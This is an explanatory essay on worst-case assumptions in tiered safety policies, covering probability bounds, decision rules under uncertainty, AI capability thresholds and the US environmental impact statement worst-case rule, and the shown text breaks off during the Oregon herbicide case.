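# Worst-case assumptions in tiered safety policies when probabilities cannot be estimated

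## The rule and the terms it depends on

A tiered safety policy sorts systems into levels, called risk tiers, by the danger they pose and attaches stronger safeguards to each higher tier. Regulators and companies use such policies for nuclear reactors, chemical plants, medical software and AI models. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) explains that the safeguards are written down beforehand so that whoever runs the policy has to decide which levels of risk are unacceptable, and commit to a response, before any system reaches them.

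The European Union's AI Act is a simple example. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, read it as having three levels. The top level bans certain uses, including, with exceptions, live biometric identification by police in public places. The second level covers high-risk systems, such as software that helps a court interpret the law. Their makers must run a risk management process and bring the remaining risk down to an acceptable level. The third level covers everything else and imposes no mandatory duties. A company saves money if its product is classified one level lower, so the method of classification matters a great deal.

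Most sorting combines how bad a harm would be with how likely it is. That is fine as long as somebody can say how likely it is. The worst-case rule is for the situation where nobody can:

*Where nobody can support the probability of a serious harm with evidence, or show that it lies below some ceiling, the worst credible harm sets the tier.*

The rule resembles maximin, the principle of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but it applies only when probabilities cannot be estimated. An operator with decades of accident statistics can use those instead of the rule.

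### Severity, probability and expected harm

Severity is how bad an outcome would be if it happened. Safety engineers usually grade it in classes. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *ATO SMS Manual* (2026), which covers air traffic services, uses five, from minimal to catastrophic. An event is minor if two aircraft pass more than 500 feet apart with ample time to react. It is major if they pass between 100 and 500 feet apart, with late detection and a high closing speed, and hazardous if they pass less than 100 feet apart. A mid-air collision that kills someone is catastrophic.

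The probability of harm is hard to pin down because it depends on what one counts as the event. Gasiola and colleagues point out that the chance that a single conversation with an AI system causes harm may be tiny even when the chance that some conversation causes harm during the year is large. A provider who wants a low figure can therefore calculate the probability per conversation.

Expected harm puts the two together. Multiply the severity of each possible outcome by its probability, then add up the products:

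Expected harm = Σ P(E) × s(E)

where E runs over the possible outcomes, P(E) is the probability of each and s(E) its severity. Take an invented system with one serious outcome, a disaster that kills a million people, and suppose its probability is one in ten million a year. The expected harm is 0.1 deaths a year. A machine with a 10% yearly chance of killing one worker has the same expected harm, so a policy that sorts by expected harm alone would put both in the same tier. Gasiola and colleagues call this a blind spot of the method, and they doubt that many decision makers would accept the result.

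The worst-case rule addresses a second difficulty. Suppose we can say only that the disaster's yearly probability lies between one in a billion and one in a thousand. The expected harm then lies between 0.001 and 1,000 deaths a year. This range is wide enough to cover every tier in most policies, so we can still apply the formula, but we can't use the result to choose a tier.

Because severity is also uncertain, the rule refers to the worst *credible* harm, meaning the most severe outcome for which someone can describe a causal path and support it with evidence. A war started by a dentist's booking system is imaginable but not credible, because nobody can describe the steps that would lead to it. The FAA manual shows how the worst credible harm depends on circumstances. If a runway's instrument landing guidance cuts out in clear weather, the pilot flies the approach by hand and the effect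 is minimal. If it cuts out in cloud at the critical moment, the credible result is a near miss, graded hazardous. If the equipment stays on but gives the crew false information in cloud, the manual lists a fatal collision with terrain or another aircraft as credible. An analyst can learn that false guidance is more dangerous than lost guidance only by tracing each path to its end.

AI policies mostly use capability thresholds rather than expected harm to decide which safeguards to require. A capability threshold describes a level of dangerous ability at which a policy requires stronger safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's definition of a threshold as the level at which a model without safeguards "may pose heightened risk of severe harm". The assessment scored that developer's framework 0% on whether it states its risk tolerance in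 numbers, because the developer defined neither the severity of the harm nor any probability.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) calls capability an imperfect proxy for risk, but notes that using it avoids the compounding uncertainties of a likelihood estimate while still taking impact into account. A capability threshold therefore already partly follows the worst-case rule, because it moves a model up a tier for what the model could help someone do, without estimating how likely anyone is to do it.

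### Other wordings of the rule

The rule appears in several forms, some of them loose. Raman and colleagues come near it when they urge policymakers to "err on the side of safety in the face of uncertainty". This guidance is hard to object to but also hard to apply, because it does not specify how far to err. One of their specific recommendations is closer to a rule. They suggest that regulators can forbid an AI model for high-impact uses such as healthcare or lending when estimates of its risk are highly uncertain, without waiting for the risk to reach a critical level.

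*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for limiting access to AI systems, uses a different wording. It grades a system from 1 to 3 on each of four scales: capability, autonomy, the consequences in its field of use, and an indicator of usage and safety. The highest grade determines the system's tier, so a system graded 1, 1, 3 and 1 is placed in tier 3. This is worst-case reasoning across scales, but the formula applies whether or not anyone knows the probability of harm, so it lacks the condition that defines the worst-case rule.

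Gasiola and colleagues describe an approach they call severity-first, and argue that the EU's Act implicitly follows it. The regulator grades severity first, and may then estimate probability only for systems above a certain severity. The worst-case rule uses the same order, but the severity-first approach includes no instruction for cases where the regulator cannot produce a usable probability estimate.

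### Three assumptions

"Assume the worst" can mean at least three things, and a policy can adopt any one of them without the others.

A worst-case assumption can mean assuming that the harm, if it occurs, will be the worst credible one. For example, if a model might help someone make a pathogen, the analyst assumes that a successful attempt would produce one that spreads. This doesn't imply anything about whether someone will try.

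A worst-case assumption can also mean assuming that the harm will occur, with a probability of one. The best-known text of this kind is IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software. Its 2006 edition told manufacturers to assume a 100% probability that the software would malfunction. That assumption covered only the malfunction, not the harm that might follow. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, explains that a wrong dose on a screen harms a patient only if nobody notices it and the patient tolerates it badly, and each of those steps has a probability below one.

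In its remaining meaning, a worst-case assumption is about the system rather than the world. It assumes that the system has a dangerous ability unless someone has shown that it doesn't. An AI company makes this assumption when it treats a new model as able to help with a bioweapon until tests rule that out, meaning they show with enough confidence that the model is below the capability threshold.

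The worst-case rule needs only the assumption about severity. Ignoring a probability and setting it to 100% both put the system in the tier that matches its worst credible harm. The difference matters later, when someone uses the 100% figure in a further calculation. The Johner Institute objects that a manufacturer who uses the figure in its risk analysis will find almost any stand-alone software unacceptable. A 2015 revision restricted the figure to the step where the manufacturer assigns the software its safety class.

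Rebutting each of the three assumptions also takes different evidence. Someone who disputes the severity has to show that the causal path breaks somewhere. The relevant evidence against the assumption that harm will occur is an estimate of its probability, or an upper bound on it. A good enough test of the system itself can rebut the assumption about ability, but evidence that terrorists are rare cannot.

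### Supporting a probability and bounding one

A supported probability rests on data, a tested model or a documented method of expert judgement. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay on forecasts of human extinction from AI, gives a matching list of the only three ways a forecaster can convince a sceptic: inductive, deductive and subjective. An insurer who prices house fire cover from past fires argues inductively. An engineer who computes a pump's failure rate from the known failure rates of its parts argues deductively. A forecaster with no past cases and no trusted model has only subjective judgement. The essay does not object to such forecasts as an academic activity, only to their use in public policy.

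*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) recommends that an evaluator who is unsure give a range, for instance that a model has between a 25% and a 50% chance of producing inaccurate information. Such a range expresses the evaluator's belief, and it supports a choice of tier only if the evaluator can show how they reached it and why the method deserves trust.

Bounding a probability requires less than estimating it. A bounded probability has an unknown value, but evidence shows that it lies below a stated ceiling, which is often enough. In the invented disaster above, evidence that the yearly probability is under one in a billion would put the expected harm under 0.001 deaths a year. If the lowest tier admits anything up to that figure, the probability doesn't need to be known more precisely, and the worst-case rule would not apply.

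Probability is hardest to estimate for a harm that has never happened. Gasiola and colleagues observe that a strict frequentist, who defines probability as observed frequency, may put it at zero, and that a provider who adopts this view gains by collecting as little data as possible. A Bayesian would start from a prior estimate and get a figure above zero even with no events on record. A standard method also gives an upper bound on the probability when no events have been recorded. The bound is higher for smaller samples, so collecting less data works against the provider.

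### The rule of three

Suppose an event has probability p in each trial, and n independent trials produce no event. The chance of one trial without the event is 1 − p, so the chance of n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high p makes a clean record improbable. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which the chance of a clean record has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Take natural logarithms of both sides:

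n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. Substituting gives n × p ≈ 3, and so

p ≈ 3/n

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this formula to surgeons for samples above 30. Surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths, and the article was a reminder that a complication absent from one series may still occur in the next.

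The same calculation applies to an AI safeguard. Testers make 300 attempts to get past a filter that blocks dangerous requests, and all fail. The upper bound on the success rate is 3/300, or 1% per attempt (the exact equation gives 0.99%). If the true rate were higher, 300 straight failures would occur less than one time in twenty.

At a success rate of 1%, 10,000 attempts by the public would produce about 100 successes. There may be none, but the test cannot rule out 100. Testers would need 30,000 clean trials to lower the upper bound to one expected success in 10,000 attempts, and roughly 584,000 to limit the chance of even a single success in those attempts to 5%. The larger figure is the relevant one where one success could cause the worst credible harm, and few test programmes will run close to that many trials.

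The ceiling should not be treated as an estimate either. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that multiplying several such bounds together, one for each step leading to a harm, gives a result more pessimistic than the 95% label suggests. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that bounds chosen out of caution can backfire in later decisions. It says it is "better to be candid than conservative" and recommends using everything known about the event. That is good advice when there is relevant knowledge to use, but it helps less with a new kind of system, about which little may be known.

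### When the trials do not resemble real use

All of this depends on conditions that a test of a safeguard can easily break. O'Reilly's *Case Summary* gives the textbook statement, which requires independent events with a constant probability. Three hundred rewordings of one trick are not independent. If the trick fails once, it will probably fail every time, so the effective number of trials may be closer to one than to 300. The probability also changes when attackers learn. Once somebody posts a working method online, anyone who has read the post will succeed far more than 1% of the time.

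More testing of the same kind does not fix this. If real attackers use a method that the testers never tried, and it works one time in five, a million clean trials of other methods would tightly bound the failure rate for those methods but not for the one attackers use. The Johner Institute says similarly that tests of medical software can give an upper limit on failures, but they have to cover all the ways people use the product, and the most representative cases come from the field. It adds that field data are generally unavailable when a new device comes up for approval. The same is true of an AI model before release.

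A clean record may also mean that nobody looked properly. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to judging evidence on the harms of medical treatments, advises readers of a "no adverse effects" claim to check how thoroughly the study looked for them, how many patients took part and for how long. For a safeguard test, this means checking whether the graders would have recognised a successful attempt, such as one that extracted a dangerous recipe in ten harmless-looking pieces.

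### Who has to prove what, and what evidence may lower a tier

Every policy that adopts some version of the rule must specify who carries the burden of proof. When the risk is unknown, a system stays in a low tier if the regulator must show danger to raise it, but in a high tier if the maker must show safety to lower it. The EU's AI Act combines the two approaches by presuming that systems on a list of sensitive uses are high-risk, then letting providers remove their own systems from that level if they judge that there is no significant risk. Gasiola and colleagues see a danger that this could allow "risk hacking", where a provider picks whichever interpretation of probability gives the answer it wants.

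The other matter is what evidence may lower a tier, which can depend on a statistical detail. Suppose a policy sets its threshold at 10 percentage points of uplift, the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task that comes from using a model. A study of one model finds an average uplift of 6 points, with a confidence interval from 1 to 14. Raman and colleagues mention two possible tests: whether the average is below the threshold, or whether the upper end of the interval is. This model passes only the first. They advise running a larger study when the interval overlaps the threshold, but that advice does not settle which tier the model belongs in while the larger study runs.

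## Arguments for and against assuming the worst

Economists have argued for a century about the problem a regulator faces when placing a model in a tier before a larger study is finished. In 1921 Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they cannot. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) uses "Knightian uncertainty" for cases where a regulator can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. He calls the uncertainty bounded if the evidence confines the probability to a band, such as 10% to 20%. The worst-case rule is for cases where the evidence sets no useful upper bound on the probability.

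### Four decision rules

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing when probabilities cannot be estimated, and an invented example shows how they differ. A regulator can place an AI model in a lower or a higher tier. The higher tier's safeguards stop major misuse but make the model less useful. The table gives the net value to society in millions of dollars.

| | No misuse | Minor misuse | Major misuse |
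|---|---|---|---|
| Lower tier | 100 | 80 | −30 |
| Higher tier | 50 | 40 | 0 |

Maximin compares only the worst entry in each row. These are −30 and 0, so it picks the higher tier.

Minimax regret, unlike maximin, counts lost benefits. The regulator subtracts each entry from the best entry in its column to find the regret, which is what the regulator would have gained by choosing the other tier. The lower tier's largest regret is 30, if major misuse happens. The higher tier's largest regret is 50, if nobody misuses the model and the safeguards were unnecessary. Minimax regret therefore selects the lower tier, because its largest regret is smaller.

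The Hurwicz rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, mixes the best and worst entries of each row. The chooser sets a weight w on the worst entry, according to how pessimistic they want to be:

Lower tier: 100(1 − w) − 30w

Higher tier: 50(1 − w)

The Hurwicz rule favors the higher tier when w, the weight given to the worst case, is above 62.5%, so an optimist with a w of 20% would choose the lower tier. In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, Stewart (2025) lists maximin and minimax regret as conservative rules, but includes the Hurwicz rule only for certain settings of w.

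A chooser can calculate expected value with subjective probabilities, which are numbers for how strongly they believe each outcome will happen. If they assign 80% to no misuse, 15% to minor misuse and 5% to major misuse, the lower tier has an expected value of 90.5 and the higher tier 46.

Now suppose that major misuse in the lower tier would cost $100 billion instead of $30 million, and leave every other entry alone.

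| Rule | Major misuse costs $30 million | Major misuse costs $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Higher tier | Higher tier |
| Minimax regret | Lower tier | Higher tier |
| Hurwicz | Higher tier if w is above 62.5% | Higher tier if w is above 0.05% |
| Expected value | Lower tier at a 5% chance of major misuse | Higher tier at 5%, lower tier at 0.01% |

The choice of rule matters a lot when the possible harm is ordinary in size. But if the harm is far larger than anything else in the table, minimax regret and almost any version of the Hurwicz rule lead to the same choice as maximin, and only someone with a low estimate of the harm's probability has a reason to choose the lower tier. Most of the dispute about the worst-case rule is therefore about whether anyone can justify such an estimate.

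One shortcut is to treat all outcomes as equally likely, which Sunstein calls essentially arbitrary. In the example, this gives major misuse a probability of one third. If the regulator merged "no misuse" and "minor misuse" into a single outcome, that probability would rise to one half, although nobody had learned anything new about the model.

### When maximin is reasonable

The philosopher John Rawls made maximin famous by using it in his theory of justice, where people choose the principles of their society without knowing what position they will hold in it. He did not recommend it for everyday use. As Sunstein recounts, Rawls thought it suited situations in which the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and would find the worst outcomes of the other options hard to accept.

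Stephen Gardiner turned these conditions into a limited precautionary principle in 2006. In his example, option A leads either to $100 or to being shot, and option B leads either to $50 or to a slap on the wrist. With no information about the probabilities, most people would give up the chance of an extra $50 to avoid being shot. Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, his everyday example is insurance, and he thinks the principle fits climate change. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) replies that a handful of practices from navigation match people's intuitions about precaution better than his principle does. This challenges Gardiner's claim to have found the core of precaution, but a tiering policy can use his conditions without settling what precaution is in general.

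For AI tiers, the condition about gains is the hardest to meet. Society may lose little if the higher tier means better security and a filter on dangerous requests, but it loses a lot that people care about if the tier keeps a useful medical model off the market. Sunstein points out that the argument for a precaution is trivial when almost nothing is lost by taking it, and that real disputes are rarely like this. Gardiner also counted genetically modified crops among the good cases for assuming the worst, an example Sunstein now finds badly out of date. An analyst in 2006 could have honestly reported that nobody knew the probability of disaster from the crops and still have overrated the danger.

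### Irreversible harm

Because some mistakes cannot be corrected later, a regulator has a reason for caution even if it is not risk-averse. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when a decision-maker expects to learn more, an option that keeps other choices open has extra value. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the example of cutting down a rainforest, which rules out every other use of it.

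Suppose an AI developer wants to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, which anyone could then copy and keep. Publication is worth $100 million if the model is safe and costs $1 billion if it is dangerous. If the developer must publish now or never, publishing has the higher expected value as long as the probability of danger is below about 9%. But if a year of testing would settle whether the model is dangerous, and the delay costs $20 million, waiting is better than publishing now once the probability passes 2%.

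This supports a rule that temporarily holds a model in the higher tier, as long as the waiting period produces information. It gives much less support to a permanent restriction. Delay can also cause irreversible harm. Greenhouse gases released during a delay stay in the atmosphere for a century or more, and patients can die waiting for a treatment.

Another argument for assuming the worst is moral. Writing about climate change, the philosopher Simon Caney argues that the people who gain from running the risk are mostly not the people who would suffer the harm. Similarly, a developer that gets its model into a lower tier keeps the savings, while the public bears most of the loss if the classification was wrong.

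### The incentive to produce evidence

A company may do better by not looking for danger if its activities are presumed safe until proven otherwise. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alessandra Arcuri argues that requiring those who propose an activity to show that it is safe gives them a reason to gather information.

The developer's incentive to test depends on the difference between the tiers. If the higher tier costs $50 million more than the lower one, a $5 million test programme is worth running whenever it has more than a 10% chance of earning the lower tier. But the incentive is to produce evidence that the regulator will accept, which may differ from finding out the truth. If the regulator can't tell a weak test from a strong one, the developer can earn the lower tier with a weak test that finds nothing.

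Arcuri would have the two sides share the burden of proof. Those who want to restrict an activity would provide some evidence that it might cause serious or irreversible harm, and its proponents would provide information about it to get approval. The worst-case rule is similar, because the developer has to support a low probability or bound it only after someone has shown that the harm is credible.

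### The break-even probability

How low does the ceiling have to be? A safeguard pays for itself on average when the harm it can be expected to prevent exceeds its cost. Let C be the extra cost of the higher tier, L the size of the harm, e the share of the harm that the safeguards prevent, and p the probability of the harm without them. The higher tier pays when

p × e × L > C

or, dividing both sides by e × L,

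p > C / (e × L)

In a hypothetical case, the higher tier costs $50 million and would fully prevent a harm of $100 billion. The break-even probability is $50 million divided by $100 billion, or 0.05%. If the safeguards work only half the time, e is 0.5 and the break-even probability doubles to 0.1%.

Under the worst-case rule, evidence that the probability is below 1% would not move this model to the lower tier, because the safeguards are justified at any probability above 0.05%. The model would move down if, and only if, evidence showed that the probability was below 0.05%. Neither side has to say what the probability is.

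Sunstein recommends a similar calculation when uncertainty is bounded, but warns that it cannot settle a case of pure Knightian uncertainty. A regulator can use the calculation to find the threshold that matters, but not to determine whether the true value is above or below it. When nobody knows, the decision depends on who bears the burden of proof.

Proving a ceiling this low is difficult. By the rule of three, a developer relying on its record alone would need about 6,000 independent and comparable deployments without the harm to show, with 95% confidence, that the probability per deployment is under 0.05%. No developer has that many, so developers would have to bound the probability another way, for instance by showing that the model cannot give the help that the causal path requires.

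The result also depends on L, the size of the harm. If L is $1 billion rather than $100 billion, the break-even probability rises to 5%. A regulator and a developer who cannot agree on the dollar cost of a pandemic will therefore also disagree about the ceiling.

### Harsanyi's objection

The economist Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, imagined a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job in New York and an excellent job in Chicago that could only be taken by catching a plane. The worst outcome of the Chicago job is death in a crash, so maximin requires the New Yorker to take the dull job however unlikely a crash is. Harsanyi added that anybody who lived by maximin could never cross a street. He thought it extremely irrational to let behaviour depend wholly on an unlikely disaster.

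This example does not count against the worst-case rule, because the rule applies only when probabilities cannot be estimated, and the New Yorker can estimate the probability of a crash from airline accident records. But Harsanyi was a Bayesian, and Bayesians hold that a rational person can assign a probability to anything. If they are right, the rule never applies.

In *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, Phillips-Robins (2022) applies an argument from Milton Friedman to American regulators facing catastrophic risks, including those from AI. Someone who says that nobody can put a probability on a terrorist attack on the New York subway tomorrow, but still takes the subway to work, is acting as if the probability were negligible. A regulator also has to make some decision, so on this view it is better to write the probability down where others can criticise it.

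Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his Labradors make, but that the dogs still face real uncertainty. He cites the philosopher Jon Elster, who noted that a political scientist could be made to give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, and asked whether anyone would act on that number.

I think Friedman's argument establishes less than Phillips-Robins needs.

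A regulator who picks the lower tier in the break-even example acts as if the probability were below 0.05%, but may have no grounds for believing that it is, and the worst-case rule requires such grounds. Harsanyi conceded that maximin gives reasonable results where it recommends roughly what expected utility would. This helps the worst-case rule, because in the break-even example the two agree at every probability above 0.05%.

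Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, offers a middle course for people who accept probabilities but want to be careful with them. She gives worse outcomes more weight than their probability alone would, while still counting the better ones. In one illustration, she squares the probability of doing better than the worst outcome. In the break-even example, this roughly doubles the weight on a rare disaster, so the break-even probability falls from 0.05% to about 0.025%. She argues that when we choose for people whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should be as cautious as a reasonable person could be.

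Buchak's argument gives a different reason for caution from the one behind the worst-case rule. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes ambiguity aversion, which means deciding pessimistically because there are no precise probabilities, from risk avoidance, which means giving more weight to bad outcomes in general. The worst-case rule needs only ambiguity aversion. Buchak's argument would still support extra caution even if a good probability estimate were available.

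### Precaution has worst cases too

Sunstein's main objection is that avoiding one worst case can impose large costs, remove large benefits or create new dangers. Eliminating the worst cases of AI would also eliminate gains in money, health and safety. He gives the example of a technology with a best outcome of $2 billion in annual net benefits and a worst outcome of a $10 million loss. Following maximin would mean banning it, which seems foolish if society can easily absorb the loss. His earlier article *Maximin* adds that some technologies offer "miracles", extraordinarily high payoffs with a low or unknown probability, which may mirror the worst case.

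A precaution can have a worse worst case than doing nothing. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson describes a lake that seems to be dying for unknown reasons. Adding iron acetate might save it, but would harm the animals that drink there. The worst outcome is that the lake is treated and dies anyway, so the maximin choice is to leave it alone, while the minimax regret choice is to treat it.

Defenders of precaution answer that the dangers of too much and too little precaution are seldom equal. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Steel examined supposed cases of excessive precaution and found that many involved no regulation at all, or mild, easily reversed measures such as a warning label on products containing saccharin. He also found that delays in responding to real threats had often led to serious and lasting harm.

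The break-even calculation can account for lost benefits by including them in C. If the higher tier costs $50 million to run and forgoes $950 million in benefits, C is $1 billion and the break-even probability rises from 0.05% to 1%. This works only if someone can estimate the benefits. If the benefits are as uncertain as the harm and could be as large, for example because the model could help stop a pandemic as well as start one, the worst-case rule gives no good reason to consider only the harm. A policy that adopts the rule should therefore require comparing the worst credible harm from the model with the worst credible harm from restricting it.

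### Drift to the top tier

Sunstein also asks the reader to imagine a society facing 10, 20 or 1,000 hazards with catastrophic outcomes and no known probabilities. At the invented price of $50 million each, putting 1,000 systems in the higher tier costs $50 billion. It also makes the tiers less useful, because if nearly every system is in the higher tier, a hospital or an insurer learns little from a system's tier, and inspectors cannot use the tiers to decide where to go first.

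Assuming the worst is especially easy with general-purpose AI models because the same model can draft a letter or explain a chemical reaction. Someone can probably describe how almost any highly capable model could lead to severe harm.

Part of the answer is that the top tier is a default. Toxicologists commonly set a limit for people by dividing a dose that was acceptable in animals by 100. They use this factor because they don't know how the substance will affect people, and they can replace it when they have better data. A policy could likewise record whether a model is in the top tier because tests found a dangerous ability or because nobody has ruled one out, which would restore some of the information lost by recording only the tier.

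The drift is harder to stop if no evidence that developers could realistically gather would move a model out of the top tier. The rule would then lose one of its main attractions, which is that it gives developers a reason to test. Unlike a demand for zero risk, a ceiling based on the break-even probability gives them a target they might be able to meet.

### Where "credible" ends

A worst-case rule depends on separating credible harms from merely imaginable ones, which may itself require judging probability. Sunstein notes that anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has already judged how likely it is. If regulators can judge one harm too improbable to count, a critic may ask why they can't judge the probability of others.

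The bioethicist David Resnik separates plausibility from probability. He counts a threat as plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, such as a precedent, a close analogy or a mechanism that fits what is known. A threat can pass this test even if we think it almost impossible. This makes the judgement easier to check, since a reviewer can examine each step of the path to harm, but the judgement is still imprecise. If laboratories have demonstrated four of a path's five steps, the threat falls somewhere between proof and speculation, and policymakers still have to decide whether four is enough. Complaints about this kind of speculation helped to end an American requirement for worst-case analysis in environmental impact statements.

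A detailed scenario can mislead as well as help. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) cites an exercise in which the US terrorism insurance programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb in Atlanta containing 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium. The programme specified the street corner, the time and the wind, which lets an insurer work out which buildings the cloud would reach. But while such details may make the story feel more convincing, each one makes the exact event less probable, because it also has to be true.

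Carpenter and colleagues want one group to write the scenarios and another to estimate their likelihood and cost. They also argue that, for the most advanced AI, nobody can list all the harmful events, let alone assign probabilities to them. The worst-case rule covers only harms that somebody has thought of, so the "worst credible harm" is the worst one found so far.

### Unreliable estimates of existential risk

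In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against using extinction forecasts in public policy, and they contrast AI with asteroids to support this. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, because the system is purely physical. Extinction from AI would depend on technological progress and governance, which nobody knows how to model in this way.

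The forecasts vary widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median among forecasters with strong track records was 0.38%. The participants had spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, nobody can support a probability for this harm, so part of the condition for the worst-case rule is met. But they draw nearly the opposite conclusion, that those who want to restrict AI must justify their estimates, because a state should not limit freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They want governments to adopt policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A reader commenting below the essay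 objects that if the forecasts are unreliable, the claim that restrictions are unnecessary is also hard to support.

So their argument supports the rule's premise but challenges the conclusion drawn from it. The challenge is strongest against costly government restrictions, such as stopping AI development. It is weaker against a company's own safety policy, because they accept that forecasts may help private decision-makers and their worry about legitimacy is about state power. It is also weaker against tiers based on narrower harms, such as help with making a pathogen, where researchers can test some of the steps.

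Their argument also makes it harder to leave the top tier. They compare two imaginary forecasters, one who always knows the true probability and another who is just as good but never gives a figure below 1%. Telling them apart with 95% confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring method and about a trillion under another. A track record therefore can't show that a forecaster is reliable about very small probabilities. A developer who needs to prove that a probability is at most 0.05% can't do it by hiring forecasters with good records, and a regulator can't use those forecasters' estimates to prove that the danger is real.

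## Environmental impact statements: a worst-case rule adopted and repealed

From 1979 to 1986, US federal agencies had to follow a rule for making decisions when nobody could obtain the evidence needed. The Council on Environmental Quality, part of the Executive Office of the President, wrote the rule under the National Environmental Policy Act. This 1970 law requires federal agencies to prepare an environmental impact statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment.

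Some agencies had been leaving harms out of their impact statements on the grounds that they knew too little about them. In 1973 a federal appeals court ruled that agencies had to do some forecasting but did not have to foresee the unforeseeable, an approach judges called the rule of reason. The Council went further in November 1978 with a regulation, 40 CFR 1502.22.

### The conditions, step by step

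The Federal Register (1986), the US government's official journal, reprints the 1978 text. The regulation applied when an agency was evaluating significant adverse effects in an impact statement and found gaps in the information or scientific uncertainty. The agency always had to disclose the gap. Its further duties came in three steps:

1. If the missing information was essential to a reasoned choice among the alternatives, and the cost of getting it was not exorbitant, the agency had to get it and include it.
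2. If the information was essential but exorbitantly expensive, or if it was important and nobody knew how to get it, the agency had to weigh the need for the action against the risk and severity of the possible harm.
3. If the agency then decided to go ahead, it had to include a worst-case analysis and indicate how probable or improbable the worst case was.

In guidance from 1981, the Council gave the example of a cooling-water facility that would suck in an unknown number of young fish. If the number is essential to the choice between two sites and a survey is affordable, the agency does the survey. If a survey would be exorbitantly expensive, the agency weighs the need for the facility against the possible harm. If it still wants to build, it has to consider the loss of the whole commercial or sport fishery. The Council also told agencies to describe less drastic outcomes that were more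 likely.

The Council added the requirement to indicate a probability late, because some people who commented on the draft feared that agencies would have to dwell on remote harms. The requirement is awkward when nobody knows the probability, but "indication" is vague, and an agency could presumably have complied by explaining why it had no figure.

Unlike a tiered safety policy, the regulation governed only what an agency had to analyse and disclose. It did not place a port or a pesticide in a risk tier, and it required no safeguards. An agency that had fully described the ruin of a fishery could still approve the facility. The regulation's history is therefore evidence about whether agencies can carry out a worst-case analysis and whether courts can enforce one, but it is much weaker evidence about whether stronger safeguards are worth their cost.

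### A supertanker in Galveston Bay

The Fifth Circuit's *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983) was the first appeals court decision on the worst-case rule. McChesney (1983), in *CEQ's "Worst Case Analysis" Rule for EISs*, noted that until then it was unclear which projects the rule covered or how broad the analysis had to be.

Galveston Bay is the largest estuary in Texas, and 98% of the state's commercial fishing industry relied on fish that spent part of their lives there. Tankers averaging 50,000 deadweight tons already made more than 2,000 trips a year through the bay. In 1978 a private company and a utility owned by the city of Galveston proposed an oil terminal for supertankers of up to 320,000 tons.

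The Army Corps of Engineers, which had to decide on the permits, calculated that the project would not make a major spill more likely. It estimated the damage by modelling the first 24 hours of an average spill, and concluded that any substantial spill might do severe local harm but would have only a minor effect on the bay as a whole. The trial judge observed that such a limited model could not support a conclusion about every possible spill, but he upheld the impact statement anyway.

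The Sierra Club, an environmental group, wanted the Corps to analyse what would happen if a supertanker lost its entire cargo in the bay. The trial judge called this guesswork that would add nothing useful, but the appeals court disagreed. Everyone accepted that no one could model such a spill beyond the first 24 hours, and its effects were clearly important to the decision. The case therefore met the condition that the missing information be important and unobtainable by any known method.

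The Corps also argued that the loss of a whole cargo was too remote to need analysis. The judges replied that the duty to analyse it did not depend on how likely it was. The Corps had to do the analysis first, and could then consider the low probability when deciding on the permits. If agencies could skip the analysis whenever they believed a harm was unlikely, they would be relying on a judgement of probability that the missing information put in doubt.

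The judges limited speculation by requiring an analyst to start from some body of data, and in this case the bay's tides and currents were known. But projections from that data did not have to meet the standard of proof that applied to the rest of the statement, because the worst-case analysis was meant to go beyond what scientists could model.

Under the decision, the Corps could still issue the permits for the port if it rewrote the statement to include the worst case. *Analysis of a Worst Case Oil Spill Requirement for a Galveston, Texas* (Meisner 1986), a master's thesis on the dispute, concluded that including the analysis would have been the better choice on both economic and environmental grounds.

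### Herbicides in the Oregon forests

The Bureau of Land Management sprayed federal forests near Medford, Oregon, every year to kill plants that competed with timber. Its 1978 impact statement covered ten years of spraying with Silvex, 2,4-D and 12 other herbicides. In it, the Bureau discussed effects on human health only for Silvex and said the others had no known adverse effects. The Environmental Protection Agency later suspended Silvex, and the Bureau kept using the others.

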